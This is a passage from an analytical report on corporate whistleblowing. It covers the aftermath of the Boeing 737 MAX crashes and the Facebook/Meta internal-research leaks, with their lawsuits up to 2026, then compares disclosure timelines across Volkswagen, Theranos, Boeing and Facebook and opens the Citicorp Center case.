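The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. Insiders deserve little credit for these changes, because investigators had identified MCAS from the flight data long before any employee's account became public.

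Internal documents and whistleblowers had more influence on the law. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, three months after the House report. Several of its provisions answer particular failures at Boeing:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the plane without a command from the pilot, and about the assumptions they have made on pilots' reactions. Boeing had argued that it did not have to share the ten-second test.
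- Managers who put improper pressure on employees working for the FAA can face penalties.
- Federal protection against retaliation, which covered airline staff, now explicitly extends to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

The act also gave Boeing two years to certify its remaining MAX models before a stricter rule on cockpit alerts took effect. Boeing did not finish in time, and Congress lifted the deadline in December 2022. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other instruments, to both new planes and those already in service. This is a similar kind of safeguard to the synthetic airspeed system that managers had rejected in 2013.

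### The prosecution of Boeing

In a January 2021 settlement, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms. Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco* puts the cost to Boeing at roughly $2.5 billion. Only $244 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The agreement cleared the company's senior management, and Forkner remained the only individual prosecutors charged.

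After Forkner's acquittal, Boeing's legal troubles seemed to be over until a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, two days before the company's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in supervising the company.

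The department then changed course and agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, in exchange for more than $1.1 billion in payments and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the case in November at the government's request. He said he disagreed with the decision but thought he had no power to refuse. Some of the victims' relatives challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court. Boeing entered 2026 with no criminal conviction over the MAX, although it had admitted the deception five years earlier.

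### Safety reporting at Boeing since the crashes

There is better evidence that the rules for reporting safety problems have improved than that employees trust them. The 2020 act required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the workforce. It found that employees were unsure which reporting channel to use and doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel thought Boeing's reorganised supervision of its authorised representatives had reduced the scope for retaliation but not removed it, because managers could still affect the representatives' pay.

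Reports to Boeing's internal "Speak Up" system rose more than fivefold in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same months a year earlier. Staff may have become more willing to report, but the panel had just blown out of the Alaska Airlines plane and managers were urging everyone to come forward, so the increase may not have lasted. In April 2024 a Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had threatened and sidelined him for raising concerns about gaps in the fuselage of the 787. Boeing said the plane was safe and that it did not tolerate retaliation. Unlike the engineers of 2016, he had taken his concerns to the FAA, while still working for Boeing.

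## Facebook: internal research, the 2021 leak and its results up to 2026

Facebook's researchers had spent about five years studying the harm its services might do when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing their findings on 13 September 2021. Frances Haugen, the former product manager, had given the newspaper the documents. The newspaper reported that people up to the chief executive knew about flaws the company had not fixed, according to its own summary, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wall Street Journal publishes the Facebook Files* (2021).

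No American agency has to approve a social network before people use it, so nobody could halt Facebook's business as the EPA had halted Volkswagen's. Most of the pressure came from state lawsuits instead. The company, which had long since renamed itself Meta, reached the largest settlement in August 2026, almost five years after the first article.

### The public statements in dispute

Haugen told senators that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public about its research on children's safety and about how well its artificial intelligence worked, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). Her written evidence, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), added the company's role in spreading hateful and polarising messages to the list. She had a legal reason to stress deception, since American law protects people who report securities fraud to the SEC,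 and harming users is not securities fraud.

Facebook contradicted its public statements most clearly in how it enforced its rules. It had long said that they applied to everybody, but a programme called XCheck, or "cross-check", shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent people from normal enforcement. The programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, the *Journal* reported, and a confidential review in 2019 had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." WHYY's *The Facebook Papers* reported that the company had created XCheck largely to avoid a public backlash from famous users. In June 2021 Facebook told its Oversight Board, a panel it had set up to review its decisions on content, that XCheck affected only a small number of decisions. In October the board complained that the company had not been forthcoming enough.

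Facebook's public figures on hate speech were accurate but easy to misread. The company said its software found well over 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. But in March 2021, employees estimated that the software was removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages, the company removes 50, and the software finds 48 of those first. The company can truthfully report a figure of 96% while 95% of the messages stay up. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of safety, replied that the important number was how often people saw hate speech, which was about five views in every 10,000 and falling.

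Facebook's alleged deception about teenagers consisted mostly of omissions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a House hearing in March 2021 that research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health when people used them to connect with others. Some of Facebook's own surveys supported this, but he did not mention the conflicting results. In August two senators asked what the company's research had found about children, and its reply left out the Instagram studies that the *Journal* published a month later.

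### Recommendations and extremist groups

The oldest of the findings dates from 2016, when a Facebook researcher reported that 64% of the people who joined extremist groups on the platform did so because its own tools had recommended the group. The company could change those recommendations, but the figure does not show that they made anyone an extremist. The software suggests groups similar to what a person already likes, and some of those people would have found the groups anyway.

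In the summer of 2019, another researcher set up a test account for a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. The account followed mainstream pages such as Fox News, and within days Facebook was suggesting groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. One test account can't show how often real users got such suggestions, but the experiment was simple enough for any outsider to repeat.

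The *Journal* had published the 2016 finding in May 2020, before Haugen's leak, along with claims that executives had weakened or shelved proposals to make the site less divisive. Facebook answered that it had since changed how it recommended groups. The documents Haugen leaked in 2021 added detail and recorded the staff's anger. After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, one employee wrote on an internal message board that the company had been "fueling this fire for a long time", WHYY reported. A spokesman said that the attackers and those who had encouraged them were responsible. Facebook had repeatedly closed groups that disputed the election result, but they re-formed faster than it could act.

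### The Instagram studies

Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, ran several studies of teenagers' mental health in 2019 and 2020. One of them, in the autumn of 2019, combined close work with 40 teenagers and an online survey of about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Its slides included the best-known line of the leak, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

A March 2020 presentation put the result more carefully, reporting that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The question went only to girls who said they had recently struggled with body image. Another much-quoted figure also covers only a subgroup. The *Journal* reported that 13% of British teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram, and Facebook replied that this came to about 1% of everyone who took the survey. WHYY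 reports that 13.5% of British girls in a survey said such thoughts became more frequent after they joined Instagram.

Facebook objected that the *Journal* had quoted selectively and that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers. At the end of September 2021, it published two sets of slides with its own notes. Its researchers had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. Body image was the only one that more of the affected girls said Instagram made worse than said it made better. Even for body image, 68% reported no effect or an improvement. The company also said that its surveys could not establish cause.

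The last objection is correct, because a girl who feels bad about her body can say that Instagram makes it worse, but she does not know how she would feel without it, and unhappy girls may simply use it more. The objection about sample size is weaker, because the 40 interviews came with much larger surveys. If a third of girls who already have a problem think a product makes it worse, the company has good reason to find out whether they are right.

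An experiment could answer that, and Meta was unusually well placed to run one. It tried in 2020, according to a court filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025. Researchers working with the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts allege that Meta then dropped the project and did not publish the result. A Meta spokesman said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. Such studies do have a real weakness, because participants know they have given something up and may expect to feel better.

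### Sophie Zhang's memo

Warnings from Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who looked for fake activity on Facebook, reached the press before Haugen's. In August 2018 Zhang found that people working for the president of Honduras were using hundreds of fake pages to make him look popular. She told colleagues and managers, but the company took most of a year to remove the network. It took even longer to deal with a similar operation that Azerbaijan's ruling party used to harass the opposition.

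Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020, citing poor performance. She turned down a severance package of about $64,000 because it would have required her not to criticise the company. On her last day she posted a memo of about 6,600 words for her colleagues, and BuzzFeed News published parts of it within days. Zhang did not choose to speak publicly until April 2021, when she gave *The Guardian* her name, documents and long interviews. That October she testified to a British parliamentary committee. Facebook said it disagreed with her account of its priorities and pointed to more than 100 networks it had taken down.

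Her disclosures had far fewer consequences than Haugen's, although her evidence was first-hand and described delays in dealing with specific abuses. Most of the victims lived in countries with little influence over Facebook, and no American legislator represented them. She was also describing her own cases, while Haugen disclosed the research of many teams.

### How Haugen made her disclosure

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 after someone close to her had been drawn into extremism online. She led product work on political misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. In December 2020, a month after the presidential election, Facebook broke up the civic integrity team she belonged to and moved its staff to other departments. That month she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a *Journal* reporter who was already trying to reach people who worked on such problems.

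Over the following months she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network. Much of the research was open to employees who did not work on it, so she could read studies of teenagers even though her own job was countering foreign spies. She left in May 2021. Her lawyers filed the complaints with the SEC in September, around when the articles began to appear, and she revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October.

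Two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), lists 17 senators from both parties as present. Haugen argued that Facebook's regulators were like a transport department that could watch cars on the highway but not crash-test them. Zuckerberg replied the same day that a company wanting to ignore research would not have built a leading research programme.

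| Subject | Earliest record | Public exposure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of extremist groups | 2016 | May 2020 | About 4 years |
| Fake pages in Honduras | August 2018 | September 2020 | 2 years |
| XCheck | 2019 | 13 September 2021 | About 2 years |
| Instagram and body image | 2019 | 14 September 2021 | About 2 years |
| Share of hate speech removed | Mid-2019 | October 2021 | Over 2 years |

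For the XCheck and Instagram findings, time to disclosure was one to two years, measured to Haugen's first conversations with Horwitz. Time to publication was another nine months. Part of that delay was useful because Haugen kept copying documents until she left Facebook.

Lead over harm is certainly negative, but its exact size is unknown. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta partly responsible for the depression of a 20-year-old woman who had started using Instagram at nine, in 2014, 2015 or early 2016. Meta has appealed. If the harm began soon after she joined, the disclosure of December 2020 came about five years after it started. Others may have been harmed earlier.

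### Arturo Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar ran engineering for user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned to Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. His team asked users what had happened to them in the past week, and about one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, Béjar sent the results to Zuckerberg and other senior executives and asked them to change how the company measured harm. He went public in November 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and he has since testified against Meta in court. Myle, in *Zuckerberg Knew. A Whistleblower Has the Emails to Prove It*, reported his testimony that harm to teenagers was 400 times more common in internal data than in what Meta told the public.

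Both numbers can be correct despite a gap of that size. Meta mostly publishes prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. If 8 views in every 10,000 are of bullying posts, the prevalence is 0.08%. A teenager who sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, would then have about a 67% chance of seeing at least one bullying post in a week, assuming they turn up at random. That is more than 800 times the prevalence figure.

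The two methods also count different things. Teenagers may report an experience that breaks no rule, and many sexual advances arrive in private messages, which a count of views of public posts misses. So Béjar's survey probably includes incidents that Meta would not call violations. But it is closer to what a parent wants to know, and Meta had the results while publishing the other figure. Two years passed between his email and his testimony, which also shows how long an internal warning can take to get out even after a famous leak.

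### What changed in the first weeks

The leak's fastest result came on 27 September 2021, two weeks after the first article, when Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. Forty-four attorneys general had already asked Facebook in May to abandon the idea. But the leak probably decided the timing, because it made the plan very hard to defend days before a Facebook executive was due to testify about children's safety.

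Congress held several more hearings that autumn. Haugen repeated her case to the House on 1 December (Haugen 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*), and the head of Instagram appeared before the Senate a week later. These hearings resulted almost entirely from the leak, as Congress had questioned Zuckerberg many times before but had rarely had his own researchers' slides to draw on.

### New laws in Europe and Britain, stalled bills in the United States

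The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, including to minors, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It addresses many of Haugen's complaints, and she spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021. But the European Commission had proposed the law, including the audits and data access, in December 2020, nine months before the leak. It passed in 2022 and applied in full from February 2024. The leak gave the law's supporters better arguments and may have made the bill harder to weaken.

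Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar history. The government set out the idea in 2019 and published a draft in May 2021. A parliamentary committee was examining the draft when Zhang and Haugen testified in October, and the act became law two years later. Their evidence came early enough to influence the details, but Britain would almost certainly have had such a law without them.

The leak had more influence on bills in the United States, but it produced fewer results there. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearing with Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. Critics on the left and the right feared that platforms would respond by removing lawful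 speech. As of March 2026, Congress had still passed no comprehensive law on social media, according to *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids*, a Reuters report in Financial Express. At least 20 states enacted laws on children and social media in 2025.

### The states' case and the $17 billion settlement

State attorneys general moved much faster than Congress. In November 2021 a bipartisan group announced an investigation of Instagram, citing the company's own research as a reason. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta. According to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023), they alleged that Meta knew its features were addictive and harmful to young people but told the public they were mostly safe. They also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta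 denied the allegations.

The federal trial began in California on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a proposed settlement. According to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years if the court approved the deal. California's share would be between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta's payments would increase if its competitors accepted the same rules.

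Some later reports put the total at $18 billion. California's announcement lists 51 attorneys general, excluding those of New Mexico, Florida and Texas. *Meta Ordered To Pay New Mexico $25 Billion For Deceiving Users* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, names only New Mexico and Florida as outside the deal, so a separate agreement with Texas may explain part of the difference. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) gives $17.1 billion, including $459 million for older privacy claims.

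The terms would affect Meta's products more than its finances. The cost is $17 billion over ten years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the more than $200 billion the company took in last year. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and could not use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agreed. Meta would have to stop showing them how many likes a post has, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for them and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor could take concerns directly to the attorneys general, and a court order would forbid misleading statements about safety. An employee who found such a statement could then report a breach of a court order, which is much clearer than the gap Haugen described.

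The leak helped this case a great deal, though mostly at the start. The attorneys general had worried about Instagram before September 2021, but until then they could not have known which studies to ask for. Once they sued, court rules on evidence required Meta to hand over far more than Haugen had copied. Without her, the states would probably still have sued, but later and with a weaker claim that Meta had lied. The remedy was slow even with her help. A user who was 13 when the articles appeared was 17 or 18 when the states announced the settlement, so the limits for teenagers will do little or nothing for her.

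### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and local governments have also sued Meta and its competitors. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers leading the families' cases, founded his practice in 2021 after Haugen's testimony. The federal courts combined many of the lawsuits in October 2022. In the first lawsuit to reach a jury, a woman who had started using Instagram at nine won $6 million in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. Meta must pay 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, must pay the rest, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

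Her lawyers focused on the design of the apps because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. They showed the jury an internal Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Meta's lawyers attributed her troubles to a difficult home life, and the company said that no single app could explain a teenager's mental health. Meta appealed in July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported. The leak helped bring about such lawsuits, but the plaintiffs still had to convince a jury that Instagram had harmed a particular person, which population surveys cannot show.

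Most outcomes since then have been private settlements. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that on 30 October, two days after jury selection began, Meta settled with the second of two teenagers in a new Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies.

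New Mexico acted separately and took Meta to trial twice. The first case relied less on Haugen's disclosures than on the work of state investigators, who had posed as children on decoy accounts and recorded how adults approached them. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled users about young people's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for a teenage mental-health fund. The jury had watched a recorded interview in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg what the company's internal research showed about young users (Lee, 2026), so research of the kind Haugen had made public still played a part.

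The second case produced the largest penalty. On 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after jurors found that 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, Reuters reported in *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and the jury counted more than 43 million violations by including everyone who might have seen each statement. The judge calculated a maximum penalty of over $219 billion and reduced it to $25 billion.

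This case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, and most of it had little to do with the 2021 leak. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy, revealed in 2018 that it had obtained Facebook users' data, which came from up to 87 million people. Some of the misleading statements concerned hate speech, one of Haugen's subjects, but the penalty should not count as a result of her disclosure. Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone was misled, and its chief legal officer called the ruling a "tax on speech" (quoted in Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn, *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*). The company says it will win on appeal.

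### Whether Meta restricted its research afterwards

On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Journal* published the Instagram findings, Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that recent events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He observed that Apple did not study such problems and attracted less criticism. New Mexico's lawyers obtained the email, which he had headed "privileged and confidential", according to a Verge report reposted by digitpatrox. On 5 October he publicly defended Facebook as a leader in research.

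Not all his colleagues agreed. Javier Olivan and David Ginsberg, two senior executives, said the research helped the company improve its products, according to Exame's *Inspirada pela Apple, Meta avaliou ocultar pesquisas sobre segurança infantil, indicam e-mails* (2026). Olivan wanted to deal with the leaks instead, and Rosen proposed concentrating sensitive work in fewer hands. The executives considered closing some teams and paying outsiders to do the research, but settled on a milder reorganisation, according to Spider's Web's *Wychodzą kolejne brudy z wnętrza Facebooka. Bagno, to jak nic nie powiedzieć* (2026). In October 2021 Facebook also told staff that it was making some internal discussion groups on safety private. An employee in Haugen's position today could probably read less material outside her own job.

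The evidence of interference with the research itself dates from 2022 and 2023. It comes from four internal documents that Meta tried to withhold as communications with its lawyers in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. Judge Yvonne Williams described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of October 2025. Researchers wrote to one another that the company's lawyers had told them to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. Others discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign studies of harm to teenagers because of the litigation risk.

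Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client sought the advice to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams ruled that this exception applied. She stressed that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That denial does not cover any studies that the company narrowed or never started.

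Other judges have given Meta mixed results. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), but it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error, a test that many debatable rulings would pass.

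The four documents date from after October 2022, when the combined lawsuits were already under way, so fear of the courts explains them better than anger about the leak. The two motives are hard to separate, though, because the leak had helped to start the lawsuits. The company also seems to have been wary of awkward results before 2021, if the school districts are right about the Nielsen experiment. Documents that became public in October 2026 suggest that this caution lasted. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta rejected staff proposals to study the effect on teenagers' health and aimed to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for worsening it. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, reads the same documents as evidence that Meta planned studies designed to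 favour the company.

Meta did allow some outside research, including large studies of the 2020 election that it helped university researchers publish in 2023. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the researchers and chose 15 more academics to join them. Meta had no power to restrict their findings, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The project is poor evidence of how Meta treated research on teenagers after the leak, because the company had announced it in 2020 and its subject was politics.

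In 2025 former researchers alleged that Meta had suppressed studies of children who used its virtual-reality headsets. According to Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research*, one claim was that managers had ordered staff to delete evidence of adults propositioning children. Two of the researchers testified to the Senate that September. Meta called the account misleading and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, but did not say how many proposals it had turned down.

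## The four timelines compared

Insiders at all four companies told an outsider only after harm had begun. The wait ranged from about three months at Theranos to more than nine years at Volkswagen.

| Case | Knowledge date | First internal warning | Outside disclosure | Public exposure | First harm | Time to disclosure | Time to publication | Lead over harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
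| Volkswagen | 17 May 2006 | 17 May 2006 | 18 or 19 August 2015 | 18 September 2015 | July 2008 | 9 years 3 months | 30 days | −7 years 7 weeks |
| Theranos | December 2013 | 2013 (alleged), April 2014 (documented) | March 2014 | 15 October 2015 | Autumn 2013 | 3 months | 19 months | −4 to −6 months |
| Boeing | November 2016 or August 2017 | December 2015 | After 10 March 2019 | 18 October 2019 | 29 October 2018 | At least 28 or 19 months | Up to 7 months | −4 months or worse |
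| Facebook | 2019 | 2019 | December 2020 | 13 September 2021 | Unknown, probably by 2016 | 1 to 2 years | 9 months | About −5 years |

The date when Boeing knew of the problem depends on whether we count from the deception of the FAA's training group or from the faulty sensor alert. The first internal warning came earlier than both, when an engineer asked about the single sensor before the FAA had certified the plane. The date of Facebook's first harm is a guess based on one court case, involving the woman who joined Instagram at nine.

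### Where the time went

At Volkswagen, the email of May 2006 marks both the knowledge date and the first warning. About 99% of the time between that email and public exposure passed before an employee told a regulator. The EPA published its notice within 30 days of that disclosure. It could act so quickly because it and the California agency had known about the road tests since May 2014 and had already heard 15 months of false explanations.

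The proportions were almost the reverse at Theranos. The problem stayed inside the company for about three of the 22 months between the knowledge date and the newspaper report. Only New York and CMS then had Shultz's complaint for most of a year. The *Journal* then spent roughly nine months checking its story, while CMS still took no visible action.

At Boeing, at least 28 of the 35 months between November 2016 and October 2019 passed before an insider spoke to an outsider. Prosecutors had Forkner's messages for eight months before the public saw them, but they got the messages from the company. Facebook's research circulated inside the company for one to two years, and Haugen and Horwitz took another nine months to prepare the leak. No regulator delayed them, since Haugen's lawyers filed her SEC complaints only when the articles were about to appear.

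Telling a regulator led to publication within 30 days in the Volkswagen case, but to no visible action for about 18 months in the Theranos case. Volkswagen's regulators already suspected the company and had a certificate to withhold, whereas CMS had no suspicion of its own.

### Four explanations for the delay

Employees of a large company may not know enough to raise an alarm. Boeing fits this explanation best, because different engineers knew about the single sensor, the repeated activations and the ten-second test, and no record identifies anyone who connected all three. The explanation does not fit Volkswagen, where engineers explained the purpose of the software at meetings, or Facebook, where staff could read studies by teams other than their own. The explanation partly fits Theranos, where Shultz worked on validation and Cheung ran the controls. Neither saw everything, but each saw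 enough to object within months.

Another explanation is that complaints went back to the people responsible. Volkswagen's engineers took theirs to managers who approved the software, and Holmes forwarded Shultz's email to Balwani. Béjar sent his survey to the executives whose published figures it contradicted. At Boeing, Pierson's warning about the factory went to the head of the 737 programme. But this explanation does not fit the Boeing engineers' emails of 2016, because the engineers got mistaken answers from colleagues and seem to have accepted them. It also cannot explain why the delays differed. Theranos rejected complaints as firmly as Volkswagen did, yet Shultz went to New York within months of the knowledge date. A rebuff may even have encouraged him, since he seems to have raised the discarded results with Holmes before he emailed her.

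Fear of retaliation is reasonable. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied employees who revealed alleged frauds at large American companies. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The draft gives both 37% and 45% as the share who hid their identity. Because these employees had decided that speaking was worth it, retaliation against an average employee would probably be worse.

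But fear does not explain the Theranos timeline. The company sued former employees in 2007, years before the launch, and still had the shortest time to disclosure. Fear seems to have changed how people spoke more than whether they did. Shultz used a false name, and Cheung and Haugen both began as anonymous sources. Fear probably delayed Cheung, who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and perhaps Rosendorff, who told outsiders nothing when he resigned. At Volkswagen, the court records describe approvals and a cover-up but hardly any threats against objectors. Its engineers had a different reason to keep quiet, since many had worked on the software and would have been reporting themselves.

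Dyck and colleagues also found that money can outweigh the risks of speaking out. American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and layers of management. Employees revealed fewer frauds at companies with more layers of management, which may have mattered at companies as large as Volkswagen and Boeing.

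Outside pressure could explain why insiders spoke in the two cases with the longest delays, Volkswagen and Boeing. Johnson spoke after California's engineers had worked out that Volkswagen's cars contained a defeat device, and Boeing's whistleblowers approached Congress after 346 people had died and an inquiry had begun. At Theranos, Shultz wrote to New York when no outsider was asking him anything, although a reporter's call and a lawyer's letter later prompted Cheung to act. Outside pressure is at most a partial explanation at Facebook. Horwitz was looking for sources, but no regulator was close to uncovering what Haugen disclosed, and Facebook decided to break up her team in the month she began talking to him.

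Outside pressure best distinguishes the four cases, though no single explanation covers them all. Insiders who waited for it took between 19 months and nine years to speak, while those who did not took between three months and two years. Shultz and Haugen were also recent hires who had played no part in the conduct they reported, so they had less to lose from an investigation than someone who had approved a design ten years earlier. Two people are too few to prove that this mattered, and many recent hires at both companies kept quiet.

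### Five kinds of result

| Case | Prevented harm | Shortened harm | Compensated victims | Punished those responsible | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | No | Ended sales, led to buybacks and repairs | Car owners, under a $14.7 billion settlement | Fines and prison sentences | Closer scrutiny of other carmakers |
| Theranos | No | Closed the laboratories within a year | $4.65 million in refunds to Arizona customers | Prison for Holmes and Balwani | No clear change |
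| Boeing | No | Little, as the FAA had already grounded the plane | Mostly airlines | A $244 million fine, no conviction | The 2020 aircraft certification law |
| Facebook | Perhaps, by stopping Instagram for children | Limits on teenagers' use, if the court approves | One $6 million verdict, under appeal | Up to $17 billion, if the court approves | Arguments for laws on children's safety |

Only one of these disclosures stopped a product before it launched. Instagram shelved its version for children two weeks after the *Journal*'s first article. The product had no users yet, so the company could drop it without losing revenue. The companies were far less willing to give up products they were already selling.

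The most useful result of exposure was shortening the harm, which depended heavily on speed. At both Theranos and Volkswagen, much of the damage was still preventable when an outsider first heard of the problem. Insiders deserve most of the credit for this at Theranos but much less at Volkswagen, where the exposure came mainly from road tests.

Compensation went mostly to people and companies with a contract. Volkswagen's customers could sell back their cars, but its settlement offered nothing directly to people whose lungs the exhaust had damaged. The court ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay investors and business partners about 97 times what Theranos refunded to patients in Arizona. Meta's proposed settlement would pay states rather than the teenagers whose cases the states described.

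Punishment was slow. A jury convicted Holmes more than six years after the newspaper report, and the first German prison sentences for Volkswagen managers came almost ten years after the EPA's notice. Congress moved faster after the Boeing crashes, passing new rules 14 months after Forkner's messages became public. Even a late disclosure can be useful if it leads to rules that protect other companies' customers, though such rules don't help the people already hurt.

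### Whether exposure makes firms write less down

A company harmed by its own documents has a reason to produce fewer of them. The best evidence that this happens comes from Meta, whose chief executive raised the idea of changing its research the day after the Instagram article. But fear of lawsuits explains Meta's later caution at least as well, and the company had allegedly suppressed an experiment with awkward results before the leak.

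The other companies were secretive before their scandals. Volkswagen's managers told engineers to destroy a document in 2012, three years before anyone exposed the software. Boeing's staff decided in 2013 to use the name MCAS only inside the company, and Theranos left inconvenient readings out of its validation reports from the start of public testing, if not before. So a company that writes little down after a scandal may only be continuing an old habit.

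Some pressures do encourage companies to keep records. Engineers cannot easily fix a fault that nobody has recorded, and since 2020 American aircraft makers have had to tell the FAA what they assume about pilots' reactions. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that 80% of organisations changed their controls after a fraud. But those organisations were the victims, so better records protected them. A company has much less to gain from better records when its own conduct is the problem.

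If exposure makes firms more careful about what they write down, later scandals will look milder than they were. A company that stops recording internal doubts will seem to have learned of a breach late, and its employees will seem to have spoken up quickly.

### Citicorp Center, repaired in secret

The four cases became famous because nobody prevented the harm, so comparing them could hardly have produced a positive lead. Suppose companies commit 100 dangerous breaches. Insiders stop 60 in time, 30 never come out, and 10 become scandals. Anyone who studied only the scandals would conclude that insiders always speak too late, although in most cases they spoke early enough. A fair test needs cases where someone acted in time, but these are hard to find because they leave no victims and few court records.

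Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, is one of the few cases that became public. It stands on four columns, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. William LeMessurier, the structural engineer, had braced the frame with huge diagonal steel members. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) reports that in June 1978, a year after the tower was completed, a student's question about the columns led him to check how the braces would behave in winds that struck the building diagonally. He found that such winds increased the strain on some braces by 40%.

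This would have been tolerable if the joints in the braces had been welded, as he had designed them. But he had learned a few weeks earlier that his New York office had let the steel company use bolts, which were cheaper. Wind pulls these joints apart while the weight of the building presses them together, so the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the wind force rises by 40%, the bolts carry 65, an increase of 160%. The New York team had also classified the braces in a way that exempted them from the usual safety margin, so there were too few bolts.

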